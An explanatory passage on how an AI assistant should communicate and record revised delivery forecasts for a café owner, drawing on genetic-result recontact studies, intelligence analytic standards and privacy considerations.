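Sending a message also doesn't guarantee that it reaches somebody. In *Disclosure of clinically actionable genetic variants to thoracic aortic dissection biobank participants*, researchers wrote to people whose stored samples contained a harmful variant. Of the 20 who received the letter, three called to make an appointment, and a counsellor had to phone the other 17. Mahajan and Lerner-Ellis (2024), in *Recontact to return new or updated PALB2 genetic results*, found important new results for 18 people and could not recontact eight of them. Those people had taken their tests years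 earlier, so an owner who uses her assistant weekly should be easier to reach. Still, the evidence favours writing on 12 March over waiting for the 28th, because an early message leaves more than two weeks to try again if she doesn't open it.

Even people who get the message may not take it in. The interview study *Patient perspectives on variant reclassification after cancer susceptibility testing* confirmed that all 20 of its participants had received the news, but some didn't remember it. One woman in her thirties already had a double mastectomy scheduled because of a variant when she learned through a relative that it had been reclassified.

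Patients seem to want more messages than a strict weighing of benefit against interruption would justify. In *Not Forgotten*, Gupta, Park and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people whose genetic results had been reclassified. They generally wanted to know about any reclassification, whatever its direction, and many took the contact as a sign of continuing care. The finding may apply less to the owner, because everyone interviewed had already received a reclassification and a genetic result matters more to most people than a delivery date. It supports letting her look up every change in the chat, but not interrupting her with each one.

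### What the message should contain

ODNI's directive requires a report to state whether its main judgments differ from earlier ones and to make clear how new information or different reasoning led to the current judgments. The explanation can be short, but it must not be boilerplate. "I've updated my estimate based on the latest information" would fail, because it could appear in any message.

The *EMQN best practice guidelines for genetic testing* require a reissued report to state clearly that it supersedes the earlier one. Without such a line in the AI's revision, the owner could find both figures in her chat and not know which to use.

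A message about a revised forecast therefore needs:

1. the old and the new figure, each with its date;
2. what changed;
3. whether that was news or the assistant's own error;
4. what it means for the decision and by when;
5. the next check and who will do it.

On 12 March, the assistant could write:

> Your oven is now less likely to arrive in time, but you don't need to pay for the backup yet. On 1 March I gave an 85% chance that the supplier delivers it, complete and undamaged, before you open on 15 April. Today, 12 March, I lowered that to 65% because the supplier sent you a message about high demand. It doesn't mention your order, but in the past, customers whose ovens came late got similar messages about three times as often as other customers. That ratio is rough because it comes from only seven customers. I haven't found a mistake in my earlier estimate. With your costs, the backup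 is worth reserving if the chance is below 75%, so I'd reserve it if you had to decide today. But you have until 1 April at the same price, and the shipping notice is due by 20 March. If the notice comes, the chance rises to about 88% and you can do without the backup. If it hasn't come by 28 March, the chance falls to about 56% and I'd reserve the backup. I'd like to know if you hear that the dealer may sell the backup sooner, because that could be a reason to reserve now. I'll check your mail every morning and write to you on 28 March whatever I find. Before then I'll write only if the advice changes. You can reply "stop" to end these checks.

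The message opens with what the owner should do, since that may be the only line she sees in a notification. It gives both possible next figures because most people expect a forecast to keep moving the way it last moved, and seeing 88% beside 56% should make that harder to assume. It also gives the chance of arrival because that is what she read on 1 March. If it gave "a 35% chance that it will be late" instead, she would have to convert one figure before comparing the two.

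If the assistant had made a mistake, the third paragraph would have to say so plainly: "I misread the supplier's '30 working days' as 30 calendar days. Nothing has changed about your order." She would then know that phoning the supplier about a delay is pointless, and that any other date the assistant worked out from the same email may be wrong too.

For a choice worth €50, two sentences are enough: "The chance is now 65%, down from 85% on 1 March, because the supplier reports high demand. I'd order the spare."

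### What the assistant has to store

None of this works if the assistant keeps only the latest figure. To revise the forecast correctly and let somebody score it later, it needs a small record:

| What to keep | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The exact claim and its horizon | Judging the outcome on 15 April |
| Every figure, with its date and the date of the newest evidence | Scoring the forecasts and testing the revisions |
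| The base rate and where it came from | Starting again after an error |
| Each piece of evidence, with source, date and likelihood ratio | Not counting the same news twice |
| The owner's costs, break-even probability and last day to act | Deciding whether and when to write |
| Each message sent, and whether she opened it | Knowing which figure she is relying on |
| The next check and who will do it | Making sure that it happens |
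| The outcome | Measuring calibration |

The assistant should add new figures below the old ones and never overwrite them, since the tests for slow or jumpy revisions need the whole series. It should also record what it read separately from what it concluded, because agents can come to treat their own notes as established facts. For example, a later session might read the evidence, "Supplier's message, 12 March: high demand, no mention of this order", and count the conclusion drawn from it, "Supplier is running late", as a second piece of bad news.

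This record reveals a lot about the owner, including what she can afford to lose, when she opens and whom she buys from. ODNI's directive allows analysts to include personal information only for a specific analytic purpose, and calls for procedures to correct mistakes in it. By that standard, the assistant can store a one-line summary of the supplier's message and a link to it instead of a full copy. It can delete her costs after 15 April. Scoring requires only the dates, the probabilities and the outcome, and a developer can pool those across many users without their names.

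Letting the assistant read her mail every morning is more intrusive than letting it keep the record. As of 1 March, waiting for the shipping notice lowered her expected cost by about €256. She can get the same benefit without giving the assistant any access if she looks for the notice herself on 28 March and tells the assistant what she found. The assistant should offer her that option when it asks for permission.

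The café owner may also want no follow-up at all. *A randomized study of digital versus genetic counselor return*, a trial of ways to give people their genetic research results, has a procedure that an assistant could borrow. Participants who don't respond get a fixed number of reminders and phone calls, and can opt out. Those who still haven't replied get a closing letter saying that the team will stop trying to reach them but that they can get in touch later. If the café owner declines follow-up, the assistant should tell her once to watch for the notice due on 20 March and the deadline on 1 April, and then leave her alone.

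Her right to decline or delete makes the assistant harder to score, because the missing cases may not be typical. Suppose 100 owners are told there is an 85% chance their oven will be on time, and 15 of the ovens are late. If five of those 15 owners delete the chat in annoyance, the remaining record shows 85 of 95 ovens on time, or 89%. A developer who didn't count the deletions would conclude that the assistant was too cautious and raise its figures.
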